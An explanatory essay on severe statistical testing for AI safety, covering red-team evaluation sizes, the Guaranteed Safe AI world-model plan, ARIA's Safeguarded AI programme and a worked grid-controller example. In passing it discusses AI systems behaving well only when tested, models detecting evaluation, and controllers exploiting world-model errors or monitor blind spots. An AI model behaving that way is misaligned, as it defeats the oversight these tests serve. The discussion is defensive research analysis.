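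| Deaths in 271 million miles | Severity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.34 |

Even the first row is optimistic. The national rate includes motorcycles and fast rural roads, whereas Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). If human drivers cause deaths on those roads at half the national rate per mile, the severity with no deaths falls from 0.95 to 0.77. Waymo has also changed its software and added cities over those miles, so they do not all test the same system.

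There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the roads where they operate, though Waymo did much of the analysis. The evidence on deaths is still weak, but it is growing quickly. The fleet added about 50 million miles between March and June, and at that pace it would cover 275 million in under a year and a half, instead of the 12.5 years in Kalra and Paddock's example. They were right that developers could not do this much driving before offering rides to the public, and Waymo has accumulated its miles by carrying passengers.

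### Rare failures in AI evaluations

The same arithmetic limits tests in which people try to make an AI model produce harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. She compares an elevated harm rate p with an acceptable rate rp, where r is usually a half. After n harmless answers, the Bayes factor for the elevated rate is

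$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n$$

A smaller value is better evidence of safety. To bring it down to a chosen threshold τ, the number of prompts must be at least about

$$n\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{p(1-r)}$$

With r = 0.5, a tenfold shift towards safety therefore takes about 4.6/p prompts, compared with 3/p for a severity of 0.95. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to meet either standard for a harm rate of 1%. For a rate of 0.1%, a clean result gives a Bayes factor of 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. A model with that harm rate would produce a clean result 59% of the time, so the claim that the rate is below 0.1% passes with a severity of only 0.41.

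Kaur applied these formulas to eight sets of test questions. Seven have the 299 questions needed to test for a harm rate of 1% at a severity of 0.95, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. Comparing two models is harder. If one has a harm rate of 1% and the other half that, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% to 59% across the eight sets. Raising it to 80% would take about 3,700 questions for each model.

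The audit measures each test's size but not its quality, and the harm rates it uses are assumptions. The largest set, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions, so a wrong answer there is not a harmful output in the usual sense. Many sets also contain variations on the same request. If 520 prompts come in groups of ten variations, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's correction reduces them to the equivalent of about 274. Because the prompts are not a random sample of real use, a test with no failures puts no limit on how often the model causes harm in use, unless someone can show how failure rates on the test relate to those in use.

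She also reviewed nine public documents from AI developers. Only one result in them gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials, so readers cannot calculate a severity for the others. None of the results came with the information needed to correct for related prompts.

For rare harms, Kaur recommends better searches rather than larger question sets. If a team of skilled testers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, one failed attempt to break a model gives a Bayes factor of 9 in favour of safety. A fixed set of questions would need about 4,400 prompts to match that at a harm rate of 0.1%. The whole attempt counts as one trial, however many prompts the testers use, because each prompt depends on the answers before it.

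Kaur proposes measuring the 90% figure on a model that is known to be capable of the harm. This resembles planting signals in a gravitational-wave detector, except that a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. She says developers often build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

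## A world model for proving an AI system safe: a severe test for each component

Few developers can test an AI system for long enough to rule out rare failures, so some researchers want to prove that the system is safe instead. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a general plan for doing this. They argue that tests alone give too little assurance about powerful AI systems, because testers can miss serious failures, conditions change after release, and a deceptive system might behave well only during tests.

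The plan has three parts. A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a limit on the probability that it does not. For a driverless car, the world model would include the car's other parts, nearby road users, the weather and the shape of the road.

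### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that the system meets the specification *if* the world model is right. A computer can check every step of such a proof very reliably, but it uses only the model, so it would accept the same proof even if the model were wrong about the world. By condition S-2, a valid proof therefore tests the world model with a severity of zero.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that the guarantee depends on the model. They want it to cover every effect that matters to the specification, to err on the side of caution where possible, and to represent its own uncertainty. They also rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone built it successfully:

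| Level | World model | Check that the level includes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | None |
| 2 | A learned system that generates models of cause and effect | Whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect, perhaps written with AI help | A full audit by human experts |
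| 4 | Models of real phenomena that simplify the laws of physics | A proof that the simplification is sound |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | None needed |

A model's place in this ranking does not show how severely anyone has tested it. A level 2 system might match published scientific models, including their mistakes. A level 4 proof from the laws of physics does not show whether a particular power cable is damaged.

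The value of an expert audit depends on its chance of finding errors, which people can measure by planting some. If someone hides 50 mistakes in a world model and the auditors find 40, the claim that they find more than 70% of such mistakes passes with a severity of 0.92. If their true detection rate is 80%, and real mistakes are no harder to find than planted ones, a clean audit gives the claim "this model contains no serious mistake" a severity of 0.8.

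Automatic checks can be much weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as one option, having language models write world models as computer programs. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), 134 of 135 game models written this way passed a mechanical audit, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The audit caught at most one of the 107 that differed, so its severity for the claim that a model is faithful was about 0.01. Some differences may be harmless, because the comparison also penalises valid choices about the level of detail. But the language models tended to add structure that the games did not have, and a safety calculation would treat that structure as real.

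Critics might say that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply because people can test explicit assumptions one at a time, as Dyson's team did with the telescope and the Sun's corona.

They also give a formula for carrying uncertainty about the model into the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that someone has proved safe will stay safe for n steps with probability at least

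$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For a controller that acts once a second, a 95% guarantee over one day requires ε to be below about one in 1.7 million. Showing this with a severity of 0.95 takes about five million seconds (58 days) of observation without a single model error. A 95% guarantee over a year would take 58 years. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest guaranteeing safety for a short period and then re-verifying the system. This makes each proof easier, but the risks of successive periods still add up unless someone corrects the model along the way.

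### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, supports work on this idea through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple launched. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as managing energy networks, under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

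In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million machine learning strand and moved the money to mathematical tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities the programme needed would soon exist anyway. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She now directs the programme, which is due to end in 2027.

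ARIA has also dropped a planned call for projects that control physical systems. As of December 2026, it is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. On its funding page, ARIA asks teams to state the assumptions behind their proofs, and a separate "red team" will attack each verified system. If an attack succeeds even though the proof is correct, then an assumption is false or the specification left something out.

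Cybersecurity is an easier place to start than physical systems, because people designed the software and can read all of it, while a world model of a physical system has to describe many things nobody designed. Ammann says that as AI produces more proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is funding tools to help people audit them.

Some earlier work on physical systems continues, including SAGEflex at the University of Oxford. The project aims to use AI agents that learn by trial and error to coordinate equipment such as home batteries. Power Systems Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex* page says grid operators have not adopted such agents because they lack safety guarantees. The project's first objective is to develop a set of test problems.

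### An invented grid controller

A hypothetical AI controller for a national electricity grid shows what testing a world model would involve. The grid runs at 50 hertz (Hz) when supply matches demand. If a power station fails, the frequency falls until the controller makes up the lost power from batteries. The specification is that the frequency must never fall below 49.2 Hz, where the grid would start cutting off customers.

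Heavy spinning turbines slow the fall because they store kinetic energy. If the batteries contribute nothing for t seconds and then replace all the lost power, the frequency falls by about

$$\Delta f=\frac{50\,L\,t}{2E}$$

Here L is the lost power in gigawatts (GW), and E is the energy stored in the turbines in gigawatt-seconds. The proof assumes that L is at most 1.2, t at most 2 and E at least 80. The frequency can then fall by at most 0.75 Hz, to 49.25 Hz. This leaves a margin of 0.05 Hz, so an error in one component matters if it alone deepens the fall by more than 0.05 Hz.

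The table sorts the components' tests by the levels that Suppes and Mayo distinguished. A test is at the data level if the main doubt is about the records, at the experimental level if it is about what the records would have shown had the claim been false, and at the theoretical level if it is about what can happen in the world.

| Component | Claim that the proof uses | Level | Where people can test it |
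|---|---|---|---|
| Physical equations | The equation predicts the fall to within 0.05 Hz | Theoretical | Laboratory, on a small scale |
| Parameter values | The turbines store at least 80 gigawatt-seconds | Data | In operation |
| Sensors and perception | The controller underestimates a loss by at most 50 megawatts (MW) | Data | Laboratory, for known faults |
| Disturbances | No sudden loss exceeds 1.2 GW | Experimental | In operation, over many years |
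| Ordinary users | Car chargers add at most 80 MW within two seconds | Theoretical | In operation |
| Opponents | No attacker can add more than 80 MW within two seconds | Theoretical | No clear test |
| Simplifications | No region's frequency falls more than 0.05 Hz below the average | Theoretical | By simulation, then in operation |

### Equations and parameter values

The equation is well established for grids with many heavy turbines, but it may leave out the effects of inverters, the electronic devices that connect solar farms and batteries to the grid. Their control software can react to other inverters and make the frequency swing. Engineers can connect real inverters to a simulated grid, cut the supply suddenly and compare the fall in frequency with a prediction they wrote down beforehand. A fall more than 0.05 Hz deeper than predicted would count as a failure.

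The engineers can estimate how likely this test is to expose a dangerous swing by producing one deliberately. If they program the inverters to produce a swing of 0.05 Hz in 100 trials and the comparison reveals it in 97, then a later test that reveals no swing gives the claim "there is no swing of this size" a severity of about 0.97. This figure applies only to the inverters and conditions in the laboratory. A national grid has thousands of inverters from different makers, and no laboratory can connect them all.

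The stored energy, E, depends on which power stations are running, so engineers have to measure it on the live grid. Suppose they make a battery suddenly deliver 100 MW less than before. If E is 80, the frequency will fall at first by about 0.03 Hz per second. A slower fall means that E is larger, so each test gives an estimate of E. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 10 and the engineers make 25 of them, the standard error is 2. With an average estimate of 84,

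$$\text{SEV}(E>80)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{84-80}{2}\right)=0.977$$

The claim that E is above 82 passes with a severity of only 0.84. The margin of 0.05 Hz disappears if E is below 75, but the claim that E is above 75 passes with a severity of more than 0.9999. If the engineers require a severity of 0.95 for the claim that E is above 80, the claim fails when the average is below 83.3.

More tests of this kind would not reveal a faulty meter. If the battery's output really dropped by only 95 MW each time, every estimate of E is about 5% too high. The corrected average is 79.8, and the severity of the claim that E is above 80 falls from 0.977 to 0.46. Engineers can find this error by checking the meter against another instrument in a laboratory.

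They must also test when E is lowest, which is when wind and solar power have replaced most of the turbines, perhaps on a windy Sunday in summer. Tests on winter afternoons could all show that E is above 80, but they would have almost no chance of exposing a lower value in summer.

Grid operators already send planted events to real equipment. Adshead's *National Grid, Nebius and Emerald hail datacentre power throttling* describes a trial near London in December 2025, in which a data centre adjusted its demand in response to more than 200 simulated grid events over five days. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* reports that the data centre shed 30% of its load in about 30 seconds during one event. That is too slow to replace the batteries in the invented example, but engineers could test the batteries' two-second response in the same way. If a battery responded within two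 seconds to each of 200 planted events, the claim that it is late less than 1.5% of the time would pass with a severity of 0.95.

### Sensors and perception

When a power station fails, the controller must estimate how much power the grid has lost. Suppose it uses a neural network that combines readings from hundreds of meters. If the network underestimates the loss by 50 MW, the batteries will deliver 50 MW too little. The frequency then keeps falling and uses up the 0.05 Hz margin in about three seconds. The proof assumes that slower reserves will correct a shortage of up to 50 MW in time, but not a larger one.

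In a laboratory, engineers can add losses of known size to recorded meter readings and feed these to the network. They can also add faults, such as a frozen meter, a delayed signal or two meters with the same wrong clock. The network fails a case if it underestimates the loss by more than 50 MW. By the zero-failure formula, passing all of 299 randomly chosen cases would show with a severity of 0.95 that the network fails fewer than one in 100 cases of this kind.

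The result covers only the mixture of faults that the engineers planted. Once the network is in use, they can compare its estimates with the losses that power stations later report. This could reveal kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant, but doing so would take years because large losses are so rare.

### A limit on disturbances

No record can show that a loss above 1.2 GW will *never* happen. A claim that people can test is that it happens in fewer than a fraction p of years. Suppose the operator fixed the limit of 1.2 GW in advance and then recorded 20 years without a larger loss. The zero-failure formula gives this claim a severity of 1 − (1 − p)^20:

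| Claim about losses above 1.2 GW | Severity |
|---|---|
| In fewer than one year in 10 | 0.88 |
| In fewer than one year in 20 | 0.64 |
| In fewer than one year in 100 | 0.18 |

Raising the last figure to 0.95 would take 299 years without a larger loss. The calculation also assumes the years are independent and alike, but the grid is changing as solar and wind farms replace older power stations.

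The severity is the same if the operator instead chose 1.2 GW *because* it was the largest loss in the 20 years, even though the record could not then contain a larger one. Setting the limit this way makes the claim false only if all 20 years stayed below the level that a year exceeds with probability p, and the chance of this is (1 − p)^20, as before.

Leaving out an awkward event does more harm. If the operator disregards one larger loss as a freak accident, the severity for the claim "fewer than one year in 10" drops from 0.88 to 0.61. As with the blurred eclipse plates, the operator needs a reason for excluding the loss that does not depend on the result.

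Engineers can learn faster by testing possible causes of a larger loss. For example, lightning can briefly lower the voltage, which might make several solar farms disconnect just as a power station fails. A laboratory can expose each type of inverter to a similar voltage dip and count every disconnection as a failure. This tests one known cause severely but provides no evidence about causes nobody has considered.

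Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong and, if it finds any, hands control to a simpler backup system. If the invented grid lost 1.5 GW, the frequency would reach 49.2 Hz in 1.7 seconds, so the monitor and backup would have to act within that time. Engineers can test the monitor by inserting large losses into its input and counting how many it misses.

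### Ordinary users and opponents

People are too complex for a model that is both accurate and easy to understand, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using **nondeterminism**, where the world model lists everything people might do without giving probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe in every case. This avoids errors about probabilities, but the proof still fails if people do something not on the list.

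Suppose the grid serves 200,000 electric-car chargers of 7 kilowatts each. If they all switched on together, demand would rise by 1.4 GW, which would affect the frequency as much as losing 1.4 GW of supply. The proof assumes that they add at most 80 MW within two seconds, which means at most 5.7% of them switch on in that time. To test this, the operator could offer cheap electricity to 4,000 randomly chosen homes and count how many chargers start within the same two seconds. The assumption would fail if the share exceeded 5.7%. If the true share were 7% and homes acted independently, the trial would detect the failure about 99.9% of the time.

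But homes may not act independently. If one company's app controls half the chargers, a single software update could switch them all on together. The trial would then test only a handful of apps, even though it included 4,000 homes. People may also change their behaviour once they know how the controller works. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may similarly become more aggressive around driverless cars.

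Opponents are harder to test because they look for whatever the model leaves out. The operator can hire a red team and plant 30 weaknesses for it to find. If the team finds them all, the claim that it finds more than 90% of such weaknesses passes with a severity of 0.96. A successful attack that adds more than 80 MW counts as a failure. But no sampling method can show how often a determined attacker would find a weakness that neither the operator nor the red team thought of.

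Engineers can sometimes replace a claim about people with a claim about equipment. For example, they could build each charger to wait for a random time of up to ten minutes before starting, and make this delay impossible for software to change. If all 200,000 chargers then received a command to start, only about 670 would start in any two seconds, adding less than 5 MW. A laboratory can test whether the delay works even after an attacker has taken over the charger's software. The model would still not cover an attacker who could replace the hardware.

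### Simplifications and the controller's search

The proof assumes that the whole grid has one frequency, but in the first moments after a power station fails, frequency drops faster in nearby regions. Engineers can test this simplification against a detailed simulator, counting a run as a failure if any region's frequency falls more than 0.05 Hz below the average. If 2,995 randomly chosen runs produce no failures, the claim that fewer than one case in 1,000 would fail passes with a severity of 0.95.

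That may not be enough, because an AI controller searches for actions that look good in its world model rather than choosing them at random. Some actions may look good only because the model is wrong. Suppose this is true of one in 1,000 sequences of actions. A random choice will rarely pick such a sequence, but a search through 9,000 sequences will almost certainly include one.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example* (2026) reports this problem in learned world models of simple tasks, such as moving a cube with a robot arm. The planner tries 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds and bases the next round on the best 30. Longer searches could end in plans that failed when carried out, even on problems an earlier round had solved. None of the scores the team examined reliably distinguished these plans from successful ones. Testers should therefore check the plans the finished controller chooses,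 and the proof needs a limit on the model's error that holds everywhere, not just on average.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, try to provide such a limit for robots. Their method compares a simple mathematical model f with a detailed simulator f̂ that includes random effects w:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x,u,w)]-f(x,u)\,\big|\le\gamma(x,u)$$

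For each state x and action u, γ limits the distance between the simple model's prediction and the simulator's average result. The method works as follows:

1. They choose sample states that cover the whole range of operation.
2. They run the simulator many times at each one and average the results.
3. They fit a function γ that is at least as large as the difference at every sample.
4. They increase γ to allow for errors in the averages and for the states between the samples.
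5. They design a controller for the simple model that stays safe despite errors up to γ.

To show why randomness matters, Sangeerth and colleagues tested a controller from an earlier method that assumed the simulator had no random effects. The robot hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The new method still assumes that the simulator's variability has a known limit and that the results do not change too abruptly between neighbouring states.

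The argument also has a gap, because the proof limits the probability of an averaging error at each state and action separately, while the guarantee requires all the averages to be accurate at once. As with the 20 groups of patients, the risks add up. If 100 independent averages each have a 1% chance of being too far off, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is. The real risk may be much smaller, because the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which is very cautious, but the stated confidence still needs a correction for the number of comparisons.

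More importantly, the method measures the gap between a model and a *simulator*, which Sangeerth and colleagues assume is close to reality. For the invented grid, this would test the simplifications but not the simulator's own equations. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) has a similar limit. It uses statistical tests to identify the region where a neural robot controller is safe, but does so before the controller runs on a real robot.

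*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) instead bases the final decision on data from the environment where the controller will operate. This is a better way to use an imperfect simulator because, in the paper's analysis, no amount of data can certify an unsafe controller, and a poorer simulator may only increase the data needed to approve a safe one. The experiments so far used computer benchmarks in place of the real environment. For a grid, someone would also have to collect the data without causing a blackout, for example by letting the controller manage one small battery first.

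### Searching for inputs that break a world model

If developers train parts of a world model on the grid's past records, those records will mostly show what human operators did, and an AI controller may choose actions that those operators rarely or never took. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, call this the action-coverage gap. When they compared two world models that generate driving videos, the one with the more realistic pictures was worse at responding to the car's actions.

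Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence for world models used in safety testing. At the first, the model's videos only have to look realistic. At the second, the model must also respond to actions. At the third, it must stay accurate within a stated range of conditions and make no predictions outside that range. At the fourth, developers must be able to tell the model's failures from those of the AI system they are testing. At the fifth, they must show that the model's results match real outcomes. Oefinger and colleagues say that general methods for recognising unfamiliar conditions do not yet exist, and that data on real failures are scarce.

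An automated search can find some of a model's mistakes before an AI controller does. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, searched for starting conditions in which a learned model made very bad predictions. In one task, a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block. Each search could try 64 of 12,016 possible starts, all permitted by the simulation.

Their method combines a statistical estimate of where errors are likely with small changes to the worst cases found so far. It found an error above a fixed threshold in 54.7% of searches, compared with 10.9% for random choice. The team then repeated its tests around the worst starts with new random seeds. The average error there was 1.25, compared with 0.55 around randomly chosen starts, so the weakness in these regions was persistent.

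We can use such figures to calculate how severely a search tests a model. If a model has weaknesses like this one's, a single search will miss them 45.3% of the time, so a clean result, where the search finds nothing, gives the claim "this model has no such weaknesses" a severity of only 0.55. Five independent clean searches would raise the severity to 0.98, whereas five clean random searches would raise it to only 0.44. Engineers could measure the miss rate for a grid model by planting errors in it, such as the wrong stored energy on windy summer nights, and counting how often the search misses them.

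The answer depends on the kind of error and the search method. In four tests on models of Atari video games, random choice or a standard search did best. Shi and colleagues warn that their searches do not estimate how common failures would be in use. If a search finds a state where the grid model fails, engineers still need operating records to learn how often the grid enters that state. Those records may not cover a state that only the new controller would create.

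## From tested components to a trusted world model: what is feasible

The hypothetical grid controller relied on a world model with seven components, but a realistic model might have 50. Suppose each of the 50 passes a test with severity 0.95. How much trust the whole model then deserves depends heavily on whether we judge it by its severity or its posterior probability.

### Fifty components that all pass

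The claim that all 50 components are sound is false if at least one is flawed. A flawed component passes its own test at most 5% of the time, and the model passes only if every component does. So for any flawed component j,

$$\Pr(\text{all pass};\ j\text{ flawed})\le\Pr(j\text{ passes};\ j\text{ flawed})\le 0.05$$

The claim "all 50 are sound" therefore passes with a severity of at least 0.95. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. It needs no correction for the number of tests because all 50 components must pass, whereas the drug company searching through 20 groups of patients needed only one success. The tests don't have to be independent either. But the whole model is only as severely tested as its least severely tested component, so a single untested component can reduce the severity to zero.

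To get a posterior probability, suppose that one component in ten is flawed before testing, independently of the others, and that the tests never reject a sound one. A component then passes with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.905. The probability that all 50 are sound, given that all 50 passed, is

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.905}\right)^{50}\approx 0.76$$

Even with such good tests, that leaves a 24% chance that some flaw survived, because so many models are flawed to begin with. Before testing, models with exactly one flaw are 5.6 times as common as flawless ones. Only one in 20 of them passes, but that is still 28 for every 100 flawless models. Models with several flaws that pass add another four.

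Someone deciding whether to switch the controller on needs to know the 24% chance that this model still contains a flaw, because the danger depends on whether it does. The severity of 0.95 measures how good the tests were. It is the same whether the model has ten components or 200, while the chance of a surviving flaw rises from 5% to 67%. So the Notre Dame reviewer was right that trust should fall as claims are added, at least if trust means probability.

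The 24% depends heavily on the assumed base rate of one flaw in ten:

| Components flawed before testing | Flaw survives, severity 0.95 | Flaw survives, severity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 24% | 5% |
| 3 in 10 | 65% | 19% |

Engineers who cannot justify choosing any one row of the table can still use it to decide how severe their tests should be. If one component in ten is flawed, raising the severity of each component's test from 0.95 to 0.991 reduces the chance that a flaw survives testing to 5%. Under the zero-failure formula, this increases the number of trials per component by less than 60%.

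If one component in ten is flawed, a model has only a 0.7% chance of passing all 50 tests at the first attempt, so the engineers should expect repairs. If they replace each failed component with a new one that also has a one-in-ten chance of being flawed, and test the replacement, the 24% figure still holds. If they retest the failed component until it passes, they are using optional stopping, and the pass is not evidence that the component is sound.

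### Interactions and omissions

Neither number covers errors that arise between components. The grid's safety margin was 0.05 Hz, and several components each passed if their own error stayed below that. Suppose the equation underestimates the fall in frequency by 0.03 Hz, and one region falls 0.03 Hz further than the average. Both components pass, but their errors add up to 0.06 Hz and the grid starts cutting off customers.

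Engineers could divide the margin among the seven components, which leaves each with about 0.007 Hz. Detecting an error one seventh as large takes 49 times as many readings if the errors are random. Testing the assembled system as well may take less work, since that would show the combined error directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend splitting a safety proof into obligations on separate components, joined by contracts that state what each component may assume about the others. They cite techniques for working out these contracts automatically, which is useful because many AI components have no specification. A contract turns an interaction into a claim that people can test. But fifty components form 1,225 possible pairs, so designers need to keep the components in most pairs from affecting each other.

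No contract covers a factor that nobody listed. For example, the controller might send its commands over a phone network whose masts run on mains electricity. If the model leaves this out, the controller could lose contact with its batteries in a blackout even if all 50 components are sound.

### When the controller finds the error first

Suppose the model misdescribes one state of the grid in a million. The probability that 100,000 random tests will include that state is

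$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx 0.095$$

This might not matter much if the grid moved among its states at random. But suppose the model predicts that nearly empty batteries deliver full power on a freezing night, when they actually deliver half. A controller built to save money will run the batteries down on cold nights because the model predicts no loss of power from doing so. The random tests would probably have found no error even if the controller was going to put the grid in this state every cold night.

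Choosing the plan with the highest rating creates a biasing selection effect, like reporting only the hottest of ten samples, because some of that rating may be error. If 1,000 plans would all really cost £100,000, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of £5,000, the plan with the lowest estimate will appear to cost about £84,000, which is £16,000 less than it really would.

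This problem can arise even when the model's errors average out to zero, because a controller avoids states that the model makes look worse than they are and steers toward those it makes look better. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a similar problem with safety specifications as **Goodhart's law**, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The most direct remedy is to test the model in the states that the finished controller visits, using the zero-failure formula to decide how many visits to check. However, the result applies only to that controller. If the engineers correct the model and retrain the controller, it may encounter a different error in the model, so they have to test again.

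Another remedy is to have an automated search look for the model's errors before the controller finds them. Dalrymple and colleagues rank such searches among methods of verifying AI systems. The weaker searches only adapt their inputs to earlier results. A stronger kind would eventually cover every input, and a still stronger kind comes with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a limited time. They consider only this last kind, or a proven limit on the probability of failure, strong enough for a guarantee. Even a search that has covered 99.9% of states can fail here, because the controller may prefer a state that the search missed.

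Restricting the controller deals with this more reliably. If engineers allow it to use only 10,000 states, they may be able to test every one, and an error elsewhere matters only if a disturbance pushes the grid out of the permitted range. The restriction also reduces performance. For example, keeping the batteries at least 20% full makes a fifth of their capacity unusable.

### Monitoring in operation

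Engineers can also keep comparing the model's predictions with what happens once the controller is running. Ammann includes this monitoring in the plans for Safeguarded AI, along with systems in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller are certified as a single unit. Certifying them together is better than certifying them separately, because the handover to the backup could take too long even if each part works on its own.

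The backup also needs a world model. For driverless cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the backup a smaller specification and a model with weaker assumptions. A car that only has to stop safely does not need to predict most of the traffic ahead.

A higher alarm threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more errors. Suppose the grid model predicts the frequency every second, and its ordinary errors are independent and normally distributed. An alarm set at four standard deviations in the dangerous direction will go off by chance about 1,000 times a year. At five standard deviations, it will do so about nine times. But if the model develops an error of six standard deviations in that direction, on top of its ordinary errors, raising the threshold from four to five lowers the chance that a single reading triggers the alarm from 0.98 to 0.84.

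Monitoring works best for errors that show up before they do harm. The error about cold batteries would not show up in time, because nobody learns how much power the batteries can deliver in the cold until a power station fails and the controller draws power from them. To find it earlier, engineers would have to draw short bursts of power from the batteries on cold nights, as they did from the turbines when measuring their stored energy.

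They should also avoid training the controller to keep the monitor quiet. That would favour controllers that exploit the errors the monitor cannot see.

### The case against accurate world models

These remedies assume that people can build a reasonable model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that they can for most of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers. He points out that no driverless car or drone comes with a proof that it won't crash, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money.

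His example of what proofs achieve is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the lander's software, but the proof did not cover parachutes, weather or broken transistors. According to the figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

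Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus would do to someone would require simulating years of activity in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. A simulation also needs a starting state, and mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. It isn't even clear whose minds a model should include to check the claim that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone.

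A reader commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that nobody needs to simulate a body, because the actual proposals concern narrower questions about DNA. Both sides can find support in the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. In one passage, they propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. In another, they want a system to verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a set limit, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

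People can test whether a machine refuses a list of known pathogens by submitting their sequences and disguised versions of them. No comparable test exists for the claim that a machine refuses all harmful sequences, because nobody can draw a sample of harmful sequences that biologists would not recognise as harmful. Dickson's criticism therefore succeeds against the proposal covering all harmful sequences, but not against the one covering known pathogens.

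In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects more generally that a world model only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing software, and is not against formal methods, but he would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

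Shifting the problem from checking an AI system to checking a world model can be worthwhile if the model is easier to test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, so a model of the rules may be easier to check than the player. This argument is good for electricity grids, where many of the rules come from physics, but weaker for human society, because nobody can write down its rules.

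### Can anyone assure learned perception?

Some world models have to be built while the system is running. A driverless car, for instance, needs a model of the road users around it, which neural networks build from camera images. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, defend the traditional view among engineers of critical systems that strong assurance requires nearly complete understanding of how a system works. People cannot understand a large neural network that completely, and tests cover only a tiny fraction of the scenes it might encounter.

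One recommendation is to surround the network with simple safeguards. For example, automatic emergency braking can rely on radar and a basic model of how a car slows down. Engineers can assure it for a narrow task, such as avoiding forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But it brakes hard, sometimes unnecessarily, and a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision.

A middle layer can reduce such stops. Suppose the main network misclassifies a dangerous obstacle as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. A separate learned system might detect only an unknown object and change lanes before the emergency brake has to act. Engineers only have to show that this middle layer reduces how often the car needs the brake, not that it makes the car safe. This is much easier to test, since they can count brake activations with and without the layer. However, Bloomfield and Rushby admit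 that it is hard to show how much protection comes from using different systems together.

In the longer term, they hope to reverse the way perception works, so that the car uses its current model to predict what the sensors will report next and corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. A large error would trigger a slower, more careful process or bring in an alternative model. This would test the model continuously, although a prediction can be right for the wrong reason, as with the networks that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law.

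They are right to doubt that a network perceives *every* scene correctly. Severe testing can still support a claim about the error rate under stated conditions, which may be all a guard needs. The remaining problem is recognising when those conditions no longer hold. Bloomfield and Rushby would use a learned selector to decide which guard applies, so the selector needs testing too.

### How the defenders answer

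Dalrymple and colleagues reply to critics partly by asking for less accuracy. For example, a model could list what people might do without giving probabilities. They also accept a limit on the probability of harm instead of certainty. Dickson says the claims would be much more reasonable if researchers wanted only rough estimates of failure rates, so the two sides disagree more about terminology than about what to calculate.

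Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a dangerous AI would need an accurate understanding of the world to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, an accurate enough world model must be possible too. This does not show that anyone could use that understanding to prove a system safe. It might exist only inside a network that nobody can read. It might also be too narrow, because an attacker only needs to be right about one plan that works, while a safety proof requires a model that is right about everything the system might do.

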